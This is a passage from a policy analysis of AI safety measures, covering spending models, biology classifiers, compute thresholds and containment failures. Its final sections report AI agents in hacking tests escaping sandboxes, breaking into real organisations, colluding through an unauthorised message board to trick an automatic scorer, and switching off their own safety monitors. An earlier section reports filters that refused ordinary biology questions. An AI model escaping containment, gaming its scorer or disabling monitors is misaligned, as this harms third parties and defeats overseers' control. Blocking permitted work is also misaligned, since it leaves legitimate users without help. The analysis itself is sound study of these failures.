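Jones assumes his figures for effectiveness rather than estimating them from data, and the best level of spending depends heavily on them. The table gives the best share of GDP to spend each year, with his other assumptions at their baseline values. Five of the entries above zero are his own results, and the others come from solving the same equation.

| Share of avoidable risk removed by spending one year's GDP | Risk 0.1% | Risk 0.5% | Risk 1% | Risk 2% |
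|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0% |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| 50% | 0 | 8.3% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| 80% | 0 | 8.8% | 12.5% | 16.3% |

The zeros appear where even the first dollar of spending isn't worth it. Jones gives a convenient approximation for this. Let $\xi$ be the share of avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, $T$ the number of years before the risk arrives, and $W$ the value of the lives at stake in the avoidable part of the risk, measured in years of GDP. The best amount to spend is zero if

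$$\xi \times T \times W < 1.$$

At the baseline this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety. If $\xi$ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the product is 0.6 and people should spend nothing, even though the risk of extinction is still 1 per cent. The exact solution to the equation shows that people should spend nothing if $\xi$ is below about 0.15.

Suppose a society spent 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety, believing that the effectiveness of safety work, $\xi$, was 0.5 when the evidence supported only 0.1. It would get back about half the value of what it gave up, so the spending would be excessive even if the society had judged the size of the danger correctly. Spending can also be excessive when safety work is very effective. With a risk of 1 per cent, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent as $\xi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8,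 because less money then achieves most of the reduction in risk.

To allow for uncertainty, Jones solved the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs. The risk ranged from zero to 2 per cent, the avoidable share from none to all, and $\xi$ from zero to 0.99, with every value in each range equally likely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent.

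Each run calculates the best choice for someone who knows the inputs, so that average isn't advice for a government that doesn't. A government that spent 8.1 per cent would overspend in every run where the best choice was zero. The average also depends on ranges that Jones chose. If safety spending is usually less effective than he supposes, zero is the best choice in a larger share of cases than in his runs.

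### Objections to the inputs

Jones supports his concern about extinction partly with a survey of AI researchers, whose median estimates were 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions how far such surveys can be trusted. He lists overconfidence and the framing of questions among the possible biases, and quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

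Jones has a partial answer, because his baseline risk of 1 per cent doesn't come from the survey and is a fifth of its lower median. Even at 0.5 per cent, his model justifies spending 8.3 per cent of GDP. But with the other inputs at their baseline, the optimal spending falls to zero at a risk of about 0.24 per cent. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can therefore accept the rest of the model and conclude that any spending would be excessive.

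A different objection is that the $10 million value of life may not apply to extinction. Agencies use that figure for matters such as road safety, where a rule saves a few people among many. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that society may not value avoiding extinction at the sum of all the individual lives. She estimates, generously, that the United States has spent $3 billion on protecting itself from asteroids, and guesses that this cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 12 in a million. With 340 million people, that implies about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model.

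Jones himself tests a much smaller reduction in this input. Halving the value of life to $5 million again gives 8.3 per cent, because it has the same effect as halving the risk. At a tenth of his baseline value, the best amount to spend would be zero. But a country's past spending does not necessarily show how much it ought to spend. Chevalier suggests that the public may want protection but be bad at judging very small probabilities, and in a 2023 poll only 9 per cent of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA. Jones can also reply that his baseline places no value on people not yet born. If he counts one future generation the size of the present one, the best share rises to 29.5 per cent.

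Lashkari also objects that Jones treats safety as something people buy with money while AI development continues unaffected. Most of the proposals Lashkari has in mind would also affect development, so the total loss includes both the money spent and the benefits of AI that people would have to wait for or do without.

*‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends an earlier paper by Jones, estimates that cost for a six-month pause. It assumes that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent a year with an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent, and that the pause would lower this risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. In most cases tried, the pause made people worse off because it postponed the growth. It helped only if people still gained a lot from extra consumption as they grew rich, and either discounted the future very little or got the larger cut in risk. The author advises against taking the numbers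 literally, and later found an error in a related calculation of the best length for a pause. With the error corrected, some pauses that the original calculation had ruled out became worthwhile.

### The biological safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used before, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. They included the biology classifiers and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. The company's policy requires ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction, and for any model that the company hasn't yet shown to be well short of that ability. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had the ability, but it "could not rule out" the need for the protections. It also wanted to practise running them before they became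 essential.

OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT agent system card* classed it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. The company admitted that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In August OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model the same way for the same reason. Fortune (2025) reported that one OpenAI employee thought releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as a best practice for other developers.

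None of this shows that the safeguards were worth their cost, because the cost test needs a probability and "could not rule out" isn't one. In an invented example, safeguards cost a developer and its users $200 million a year and halve the risk of an AI-assisted outbreak that would do $1 trillion of damage. They are worth having if the yearly probability of that outbreak without them is above 1 in 2,500. A reasonable person in 2025 could have put the probability above or below that figure. Anterola and colleagues tried to quantify this kind of threat a year later and found the evidence too limited.

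The classifiers' drawbacks are better documented. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 4 to add only "moderate" computing costs. For the first research version, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports the 23.7 per cent overhead and a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals of harmless requests, although the rise on live traffic was not statistically significant. The newer version adds about 1 per cent to computing and refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. That is about 500 refusals per million harmless requests, compared with about 3,800 extra refusals per million for the first version.

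The saving in computing comes mostly from checking in two stages. A detector that needs very little computing, because it reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a more demanding classifier. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that the whole system uses a fortieth of the computing needed to run the baseline classifier on every conversation. A safeguard that was excessive because of the computing it required might therefore no longer be excessive on those grounds.

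Anthropic also tried to limit the disruption its classifiers caused. It intended them to block extended help with weapons, not single facts that anyone can look up, and it let vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

### What a trial with novices found

The best evidence on benefits appeared several months later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks modelled on producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the help that safeguards are supposed to block.

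Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant, and they tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

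The 2025 safeguards came before the trial's results. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Anthropic acted before it began, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent while it was under way. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. People who expected AI to more than double a novice's chances had good reason to want safeguards, even if the forecast later proved too high.

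The result is also imprecise, because so few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for those tasks is a 1.32-fold increase, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The forecasters' figures imply a 2.25-fold increase, which is just inside that interval. If the danger is proportional to the extra success that AI brings, the central estimate implies about a quarter of the danger that the forecasts did (an extra 0.32 against an extra 1.25). A safeguard whose benefit seemed to be four times its burden on the forecasts would then have a benefit roughly equal to its burden, and one that seemed barely worthwhile would be excessive.

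The trial also did not test the people who might do the most harm. Its participants were ordinary volunteers, most of them undergraduates, while an attack needs only one unusually capable and determined person. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. But they supplied a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the trial could also make the task look easier than it is.

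In June 2026 Anthropic said that a much newer model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That is a reason for safeguards on Mythos 5, but it gives little evidence of whether novices could have misused Opus 4. It fits the company's other reason for acting early, which was to have a working system ready when a more dangerous model arrived.

The precautions seem reasonable given what anyone could know in mid-2025. Their published drawbacks were modest, the companies could reverse the precautions, and informed people expected AI to help novices substantially. The case for the precautions would be much weaker if they had shut biologists out completely, as safeguards came close to doing a year later.

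### When the false refusals pile up

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. According to Silicon Canals, the company admitted that it had made the safeguards "overly conservative", and Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without handing over to the weaker model. An average over all traffic hides this kind of overblocking. If one request in a hundred is about biology, a filter that blocks every biology request still leaves 99 per cent of traffic unaffected.

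Some false refusals are unavoidable. Tom's Guide points out in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that a legitimate scientist and someone planning an attack could ask many of the same questions. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that it knew its broad filter would frustrate biologists but chose it because misuse could be catastrophic. The filter also let the company release the model to everyone else.

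By August Anthropic had a more precise filter, which The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* says reduced the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. If the new filter protects as well as the old one, most of the earlier blocking did nothing for safety. The launch decision may still have been right, because the better filter wasn't ready in June. Anthropic could have held the model back for two months, but that would have left biologists no better off and deprived all other users of the model. Anthropic was also setting up a separate programme to give approved biologists access to Mythos 5.

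The rate of false refusals can be misleading in another way if a safeguard is hidden. Fable 5 also limited help with developing advanced AI models, at first without telling users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives. After AI researchers complained, the company made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. The hidden version had refused fewer legitimate requests, but the people it affected couldn't know to try another model.

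## Mistargeted measures

Anthropic's first filters on Fable 5 blocked too much, but they did block questions about the danger that worried the company. A mistargeted measure is aimed at something else. Planners can prepare for the wrong threat, or rely on an indicator that no longer tracks the danger. They can also restrict one technology and so push people towards another with unknown dangers.

### Preparing for the wrong threat

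From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic was at the top of the British government's risk register. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that the resulting plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19, and that this made the response ineffective. "Ineffective" may be too strong, since stocks of protective equipment are useful against any respiratory disease, but isolating the sick does much less good when people are infectious before they feel ill. According to the paper, an official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

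Putting influenza first was not obviously a mistake, because influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The weakness was to let the likeliest pandemic stand in for all the others. Suppose that a specialised plan would prevent 80 per cent of the harm from an influenza pandemic but only 10 per cent of the harm from any other kind. A general plan at the same price would prevent 50 per cent of the harm from either. If the next pandemic has probability $p$ of being influenza, and all kinds would do equal harm, the specialised plan is better when

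$$80p + 10(1-p) > 50,$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 57 per cent. Influenza could be much likelier than any single rival and still fall short of that.

In the American case that Mengesha and colleagues use, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) worked from 15 national planning scenarios to decide what abilities the country needed in an emergency. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues say this skewed the resulting list of abilities towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. If planners ranked each ability by the number of scenarios that call for it, an ability useful only in the terrorism scenarios would score up to 12, while one useful only in the others would score at most 3. That ranking would be right only if terrorism were about four times as important as everything else in the scenarios, but planners could produce it without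 believing that.

Mengesha and colleagues think governments are repeating the error with AI by ranking threats on likelihood and impact and then preparing for a few specific ones. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. A cut-off on likelihood alone ignores the size of the harm. It would exclude a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000 that would kill 60 million people, an expected 300 deaths a year, regardless of what prevention would cost.

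Mengesha and colleagues would instead choose scenarios that differ as much as possible along stated dimensions. They admit that some bias may be unavoidable. Their pilot covers only four kinds of threat, which they picked from existing literature: concentration of power, loss of control, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

### When the indicator drifts: training compute

Several laws on advanced AI use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models to cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act treats models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at $10^{26}$, and includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement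 learning by the developer in the count (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

Compute was a practical measure for deciding which models the law would cover. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. A developer therefore knows early whether the law will apply, whereas test results are not available until a model exists, and its effects on society appear only after release. Compute was also a reasonable guide to ability, since models trained with more of it tended to be better.

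In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. He warned in his veto message that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group to draft a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025), which resulted in Bommasani and colleagues' report.

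A year after the veto, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, a prominent example of ability increasing without more training compute. In pre-training, the first of two main stages of training, a model learns from a very large amount of data. In post-training, the developer refines its behaviour and reasoning. Until recently, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make extra post-training much more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about ten. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2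 million on post-training can get the same overall performance by spending $20 million and $2 million.

A tenfold reduction in training compute is as large as the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. A model that would once have needed $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations might now need about $5 \times 10^{25}$, which would take it out of California's definition even though its abilities would be the same. OpenAI gave GPT-5 extra biological safeguards, so it evidently did not treat lower compute as a sign of lower danger.

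The estimate is limited as evidence against thresholds. It doesn't show that GPT-5 fell below either legal threshold. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten rough, and the figure covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected the drop to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more compute than GPT-4.5. That would partly restore the link between compute and ability, though a developer with fewer resources could still use the methods that need less compute.

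Bommasani and colleagues list other reasons for the link to weaken:

- Models that handle different media, such as text or images, need very different amounts of compute.
- Algorithms improve, so the same operations buy more ability each year.
- Developers now use more compute when a model answers questions, and training compute leaves this out.
- A small model can learn from a large one's output, and it is unclear whether the large model's training should count towards the small one's total.
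- The measure ignores how a developer releases a model and how many people use it.

Small models also catch up quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, abilities that appear in the leading models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer.

A fixed compute threshold catches more and more models that are no longer exceptional. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ training operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those will be well behind the leading models by then. The thresholds may have been reasonable when legislators chose them, but they become mistargeted if nobody moves or replaces them as the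 technology changes.

### A harmless large model and a dangerous small one

In an invented example, the model trained with more compute is less dangerous than the one trained with less. One company uses $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train a general assistant in a hundred languages. The assistant is poor at hacking and has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a cyberattack that would cause 300 units of harm. Another company uses $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and the output of a larger model to train a model that specialises in finding software flaws. This model has a 10 per cent chance of contributing to such an attack. A safety review costs 8 per model and removes 80 per cent of the expected harm, as the guards do in the release example.

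| Policy | Expected cost, large assistant | Expected cost, small hacking model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Review models above $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ | 8.6 | 30 | 38.6 |
| Review both | 8.6 | 14 | 22.6 |
| Review only the hacking model | 3 | 14 | 17 |

The threshold is worse than having no rule, because reviewing the assistant adds 8 to the total and prevents only 2.4 of harm, while the hacking model goes unreviewed. No compute threshold can achieve the best total of 17, because any threshold low enough to catch the hacking model also catches the assistant. Lowering the threshold helps if these are the only two models. But reviewing the hacking model reduces the total by 16, and each harmless model like the assistant that comes under review adds 5.6, so if three such models fall between the old threshold and the new one, lowering it makes the total worse.

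Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute should be only a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if governments use compute at all, it may work best as an easy way to find companies that deserve a closer look, and that it should not be used alone. The EU has a somewhat similar system. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company above the threshold can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk.

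In the invented example, suppose that regulators apply an accurate test of hacking ability to every model above the line, and that each test adds 1 to the total. The assistant passes and avoids the review, so the total falls from 38.6 to 34. That is still more than the 33 with no rule, because the hacking model is below the line and is never tested. A right of appeal has the same limit, since it helps only harmless models that were wrongly included. To catch dangerous models that were wrongly left out, regulators need a very broad first filter or another way to reach models below the line. If they test both models, the total is 19, which is 14 less than with no rule. They could then test up to 13 other harmless models and the total would still be lower than with no rule.

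Bommasani and colleagues note that European regulators can also consider a model's capabilities and number of users, and that a scientific panel can alert them to models that the numerical thresholds miss. The Commission can also amend the compute threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but it can only advise the legislature. SB 53 also directs the department to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute was attractive as a measure because it has these qualities, so the department may be inclined to keep it.

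Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill's text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, applies this revenue threshold in addition to the compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. California's SB 53 has the same two thresholds. It requires every developer above the compute threshold to publish basic information about its new models and report serious incidents, but only those that also exceed the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

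Revenue is a sensible measure of which developers can afford paperwork, but a poor guide to which models are dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to match each threshold to its purpose, and a revenue threshold suits the purpose of sparing start-ups. They also caution against general measures of company size, because small firms can build influential and risky models (their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek) and a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

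Thresholds based on test results or the number of users would track the danger more closely. Bommasani and colleagues call them promising but see practical problems with both. There is no agreement on which tests to trust, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may not know who is using it.

### Steering towards an untested alternative

Refrigerators once relied on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. Governments forced a switch to other chemicals, including hydrofluorocarbons. Hydrofluorocarbons spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down too. The original switch was still worthwhile, in part because chlorofluorocarbons also warm the climate. But a forced switch can go wrong when people know much less about the substitute than about what it replaces.

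*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models this problem with a general-purpose technology that can develop along two paths, A and B. Each path is independently harmful with the same probability $\mu$, which is at most one half. The quality of each path starts at zero and rises by $\Delta$ when research on it succeeds, which can happen once in each of two periods. Some businesses are better suited to A and others to B. If everyone uses A at quality $Q$, the average benefit is $Q/2$, and if A is harmful, the average harm is $\delta/2$.

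Harm shows only through use. If a share $I$ of businesses use a path for one period and no harm appears, the probability that it is harmful falls to

$$\frac{\mu(1-I)}{1-\mu I}.$$

This is the formula for a clean test in the release example, except that the share of businesses using the technology replaces the share of hazards that the test catches. If $\mu$ is 0.4 and half the businesses use A without trouble, A's probability drops to 0.25. If nobody uses B, its probability stays at 0.4, however long people wait.

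Suppose that $\Delta$ is 10, $\delta$ is 15 and $\mu$ is 0.4. In the first period research on A succeeds and research on B fails, so every business uses A, and A turns out to be harmful. At its present quality A is worth 10 and does 15 of harm, so people should stop using it. If the government bans its use, nobody can profit from improving A, and all the researchers move to B. If they succeed, every business adopts B, because the ban covers only harm that someone has already demonstrated. On average B is then worth

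$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10 - 0.4 \times 15) = 2.$$

The average gain of 2 combines a 60 per cent chance of gaining 5 with a 40 per cent chance of losing 2.5. In the bad case, the country has replaced one harmful technology with another and finds out only after everyone has adopted the new one.

Now suppose that the researchers stay with A and succeed. Its quality rises to 20 while its harm remains 15, so it is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(20-15) = 2.5$, with no uncertainty. More research on the path known to be harmful is therefore the better bet here. In general, the leading path deserves more than half of the researchers when

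$$\mu > \frac{\delta - \Delta}{\delta},$$

which is one third with these numbers. If $\mu$ were 0.3, B would be worth 2.75 and would deserve the larger share. Gans's ideal planner never puts everyone on one path, because each extra researcher on the same path adds less to its chance of success.

Banning research into A but not its use has even worse results than the ban on use. Researchers still move to B, and if they fail, businesses keep using A at a quality where it does more harm than good.

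A tax is better than a ban, but a tax that applies only to proven harm can lead businesses to choose the wrong technology. Suppose that research on both technologies succeeds in the second period, and that users of A pay for its full harm while users of B pay nothing because its harm is unproven. A has quality 20 but a net value of 5 after the tax, while B keeps its full value of 10. Each business weighs these values by how well each technology suits it, and a third of businesses choose A. But B's expected harm is 6, so its true value is only 4, and the best share for A is five ninths. About 22 per cent of businesses therefore choose the untested technology when A would have been a better choice.

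Gans prefers liability, under which users pay for whatever harm appears. This gives businesses a reason to think about B's possible dangers before anyone has proved them. He assumes that no one can pay more than the technology was worth to them, so B's users expect to pay 4 of the expected harm of 6. Under liability, 45 per cent of businesses choose A, which is closer to the ideal 56 per cent than the share under the tax. (The formula in Gans's table has a plus sign where this calculation needs a minus.)

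The case for more research on a harmful path depends heavily on assuming that the harm lies between $\Delta$ and $2\Delta$, so that A is not worth using after one advance but is after two. If the harm were above $2\Delta$, people should never use a path they know to be harmful, and Gans accepts that the case for a ban is then stronger. He also assumes that the harm stays the same as the technology improves. That is doubtful for AI, because a model that is better at writing software may also be better at attacking it. If the harm doubled with the quality, improving A to 20 would raise its harm to 30, and its average value would be $-5$.

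Other assumptions favour A less directly. If researchers could discover harm in the laboratory, as AI developers try to do with tests before release, people could learn about B without everyone adopting it. Gans says this would add a motive for precaution and make research into harms a priority. On the other hand, if the two paths shared the same dangers, discovering that A was harmful would make B look worse. Two AI systems that learn in similar ways from similar data might well share dangers.

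Gans offers no data on whether bans have pushed AI research in this way, and his model doesn't cover a catastrophe that would end the experiment in the first period. The model is still useful for assessing any proposed ban, because it suggests asking where the people and money will go next and how much anyone knows about the dangers there.

### Finding the error early

Planners can look for these mistakes before an accident happens. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method widely used in aviation, examines how a system of people, software and rules can fail even when every part works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) proposes the method for AI developers, whose published safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards.

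The analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then maps who or what controls each process, which commands they give and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these failures could happen.

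For the compute threshold, the command might be "the regulator orders a safety review". An analyst who asks when the regulator might fail to order a needed review will quickly find the case of the small hacking model. Asking when an order might do harm reveals the case of the large assistant, whose review could keep scarce experts from more dangerous models. An order might also come after people have downloaded the model, or the review might end at release, before customers modify the model.

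The method can also uncover faults in a threat model. An analyst studying the order to isolate infectious people would ask when an infectious person might not receive it, and one answer is when that person has no symptoms. An analyst could ask this without knowing about COVID-19, though the answer is easier to give now. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google judged that finding them at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made that judgment in hindsight and about the reliability of an online service, so it is only indirect evidence that the method would help with AI safety.

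STPA is much weaker against omitted hazards. It begins with a list of losses and hazards, and Mylius takes the hazards in his demonstration from an existing threat model. The four questions can reveal an overlooked cause of a listed harm, but they can't reveal a harm that was left off the list. If the analyst of the compute threshold had listed only cyberattacks, even careful use of the questions would not reveal that the models might help someone seize political power.

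Regulators can also check a compute threshold directly by testing some of the models below it. Suppose they pick 20 at random from a large number of these models, apply an accurate test for dangerous abilities, and find none. If 14 per cent of the models below the threshold were dangerous, they would still get this result about one time in twenty. A small sample can therefore show that a threshold misses many dangerous models, but it can't show that the threshold misses few. It also can't reveal a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

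Reports of accidents and near misses are the best hope for catching threats that regulators did not anticipate. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators define a reportable incident by the damage done, so that they can learn of threats without having to list every possible cause. But something must go wrong before there is anything to report, and people often fail to report even when the law requires it. California's SB 53 is narrower than this proposal. It requires developers to report only four listed kinds of incident, and only for models above its compute threshold. It encourages but does not require reports about other models, so incidents involving a dangerous model below the threshold may go unreported.

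## Inadequate measures

Several times in 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the computers of real organisations. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) The testers knew that the agents would try to hack and had taken steps to confine them. These precautions addressed the right hazard but were too weak, too late or too narrow.

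Hazard B from the release example, with an expected harm of 30, can show how these faults differ. Suppose a guard stops a share $e$ of the harm wherever it operates, covers a share $k$ of the places where the harm could start, and is running for a share $t$ of the time that the danger lasts. If the harm is equally likely in every place and at every moment, the guard prevents

$$e \times k \times t \times 30.$$

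With $e = 0.8$, $k = 0.5$ and $t = 0.75$, the guard prevents 9. Making it perfect wherever it operates raises this number only to 11.25, while extending it to every place without strengthening it raises the number to 18. A planner who responds to a guard's failure only by choosing a stronger one may therefore gain little. The formula also overestimates how much narrow guards prevent, because an agent that keeps trying until something works is likely to end up in a place the guard doesn't cover.

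### Monitoring that left out the tests

Developers usually test a model's hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. They often switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model to hack, to see what it can do without them. Containment then depends on the sandbox and on whoever is watching it.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in this way reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI by three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test.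 About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox and relied on it to contain the agents, but software within it had flaws that were then unknown. The leaders who handled security incidents also did not realise that agents working on separate tasks were pooling what they found. OpenAI had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the company did not run them on these tests, although it ran them on many of its main training runs and on most of its internal coding agents.

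OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this behaviour. Even so, its monitoring at the time looks inadequate given what was known beforehand. OpenAI had already built the monitors, so running them on another kind of job would mainly have required more computing power, and even a small chance of a breach could have justified that.

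OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also isolating its sandboxes more strictly and has paused some training. After the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Greenblatt notes that the investigators' remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs, so this account of what failed comes largely from the company. Gaps in monitoring persisted into the autumn, when OpenAI found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

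### One layer of containment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Two of the organisations had not noticed the access when Anthropic contacted them.

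An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Irregular and Anthropic both believed that the test machines had no internet connection, and Anthropic told the models so. The machines were in fact connected, because of a misunderstanding between the companies. Neither had checked every network path beforehand, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic concludes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

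Six failures in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 23,500, which is too high for a safeguard used that many times. If runs fail independently, a developer who wants less than a 10 per cent chance of any breach in that many runs needs a failure rate below about one in 1.3 million. A single layer is very unlikely to be that reliable. Two layers that each fail once in 1,200 runs would be enough, provided they don't fail for the same reason.

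Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so Anthropic's real failures were not independent. Its written instructions also failed to act as a second layer, because they were correct only if the sandbox was sealed. When it wasn't, they encouraged the models to treat real computers as part of the exercise. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The first wording still prohibits access if the connection turns out to be open.

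Anthropic paused its hacking tests while it made other changes. If a model tries to leave its sandbox or unexpectedly gets internet access, a new classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also asked its testing partners to verify the isolation before every test, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor the runs as they happen.

### A judgment that went out of date

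*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026 with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

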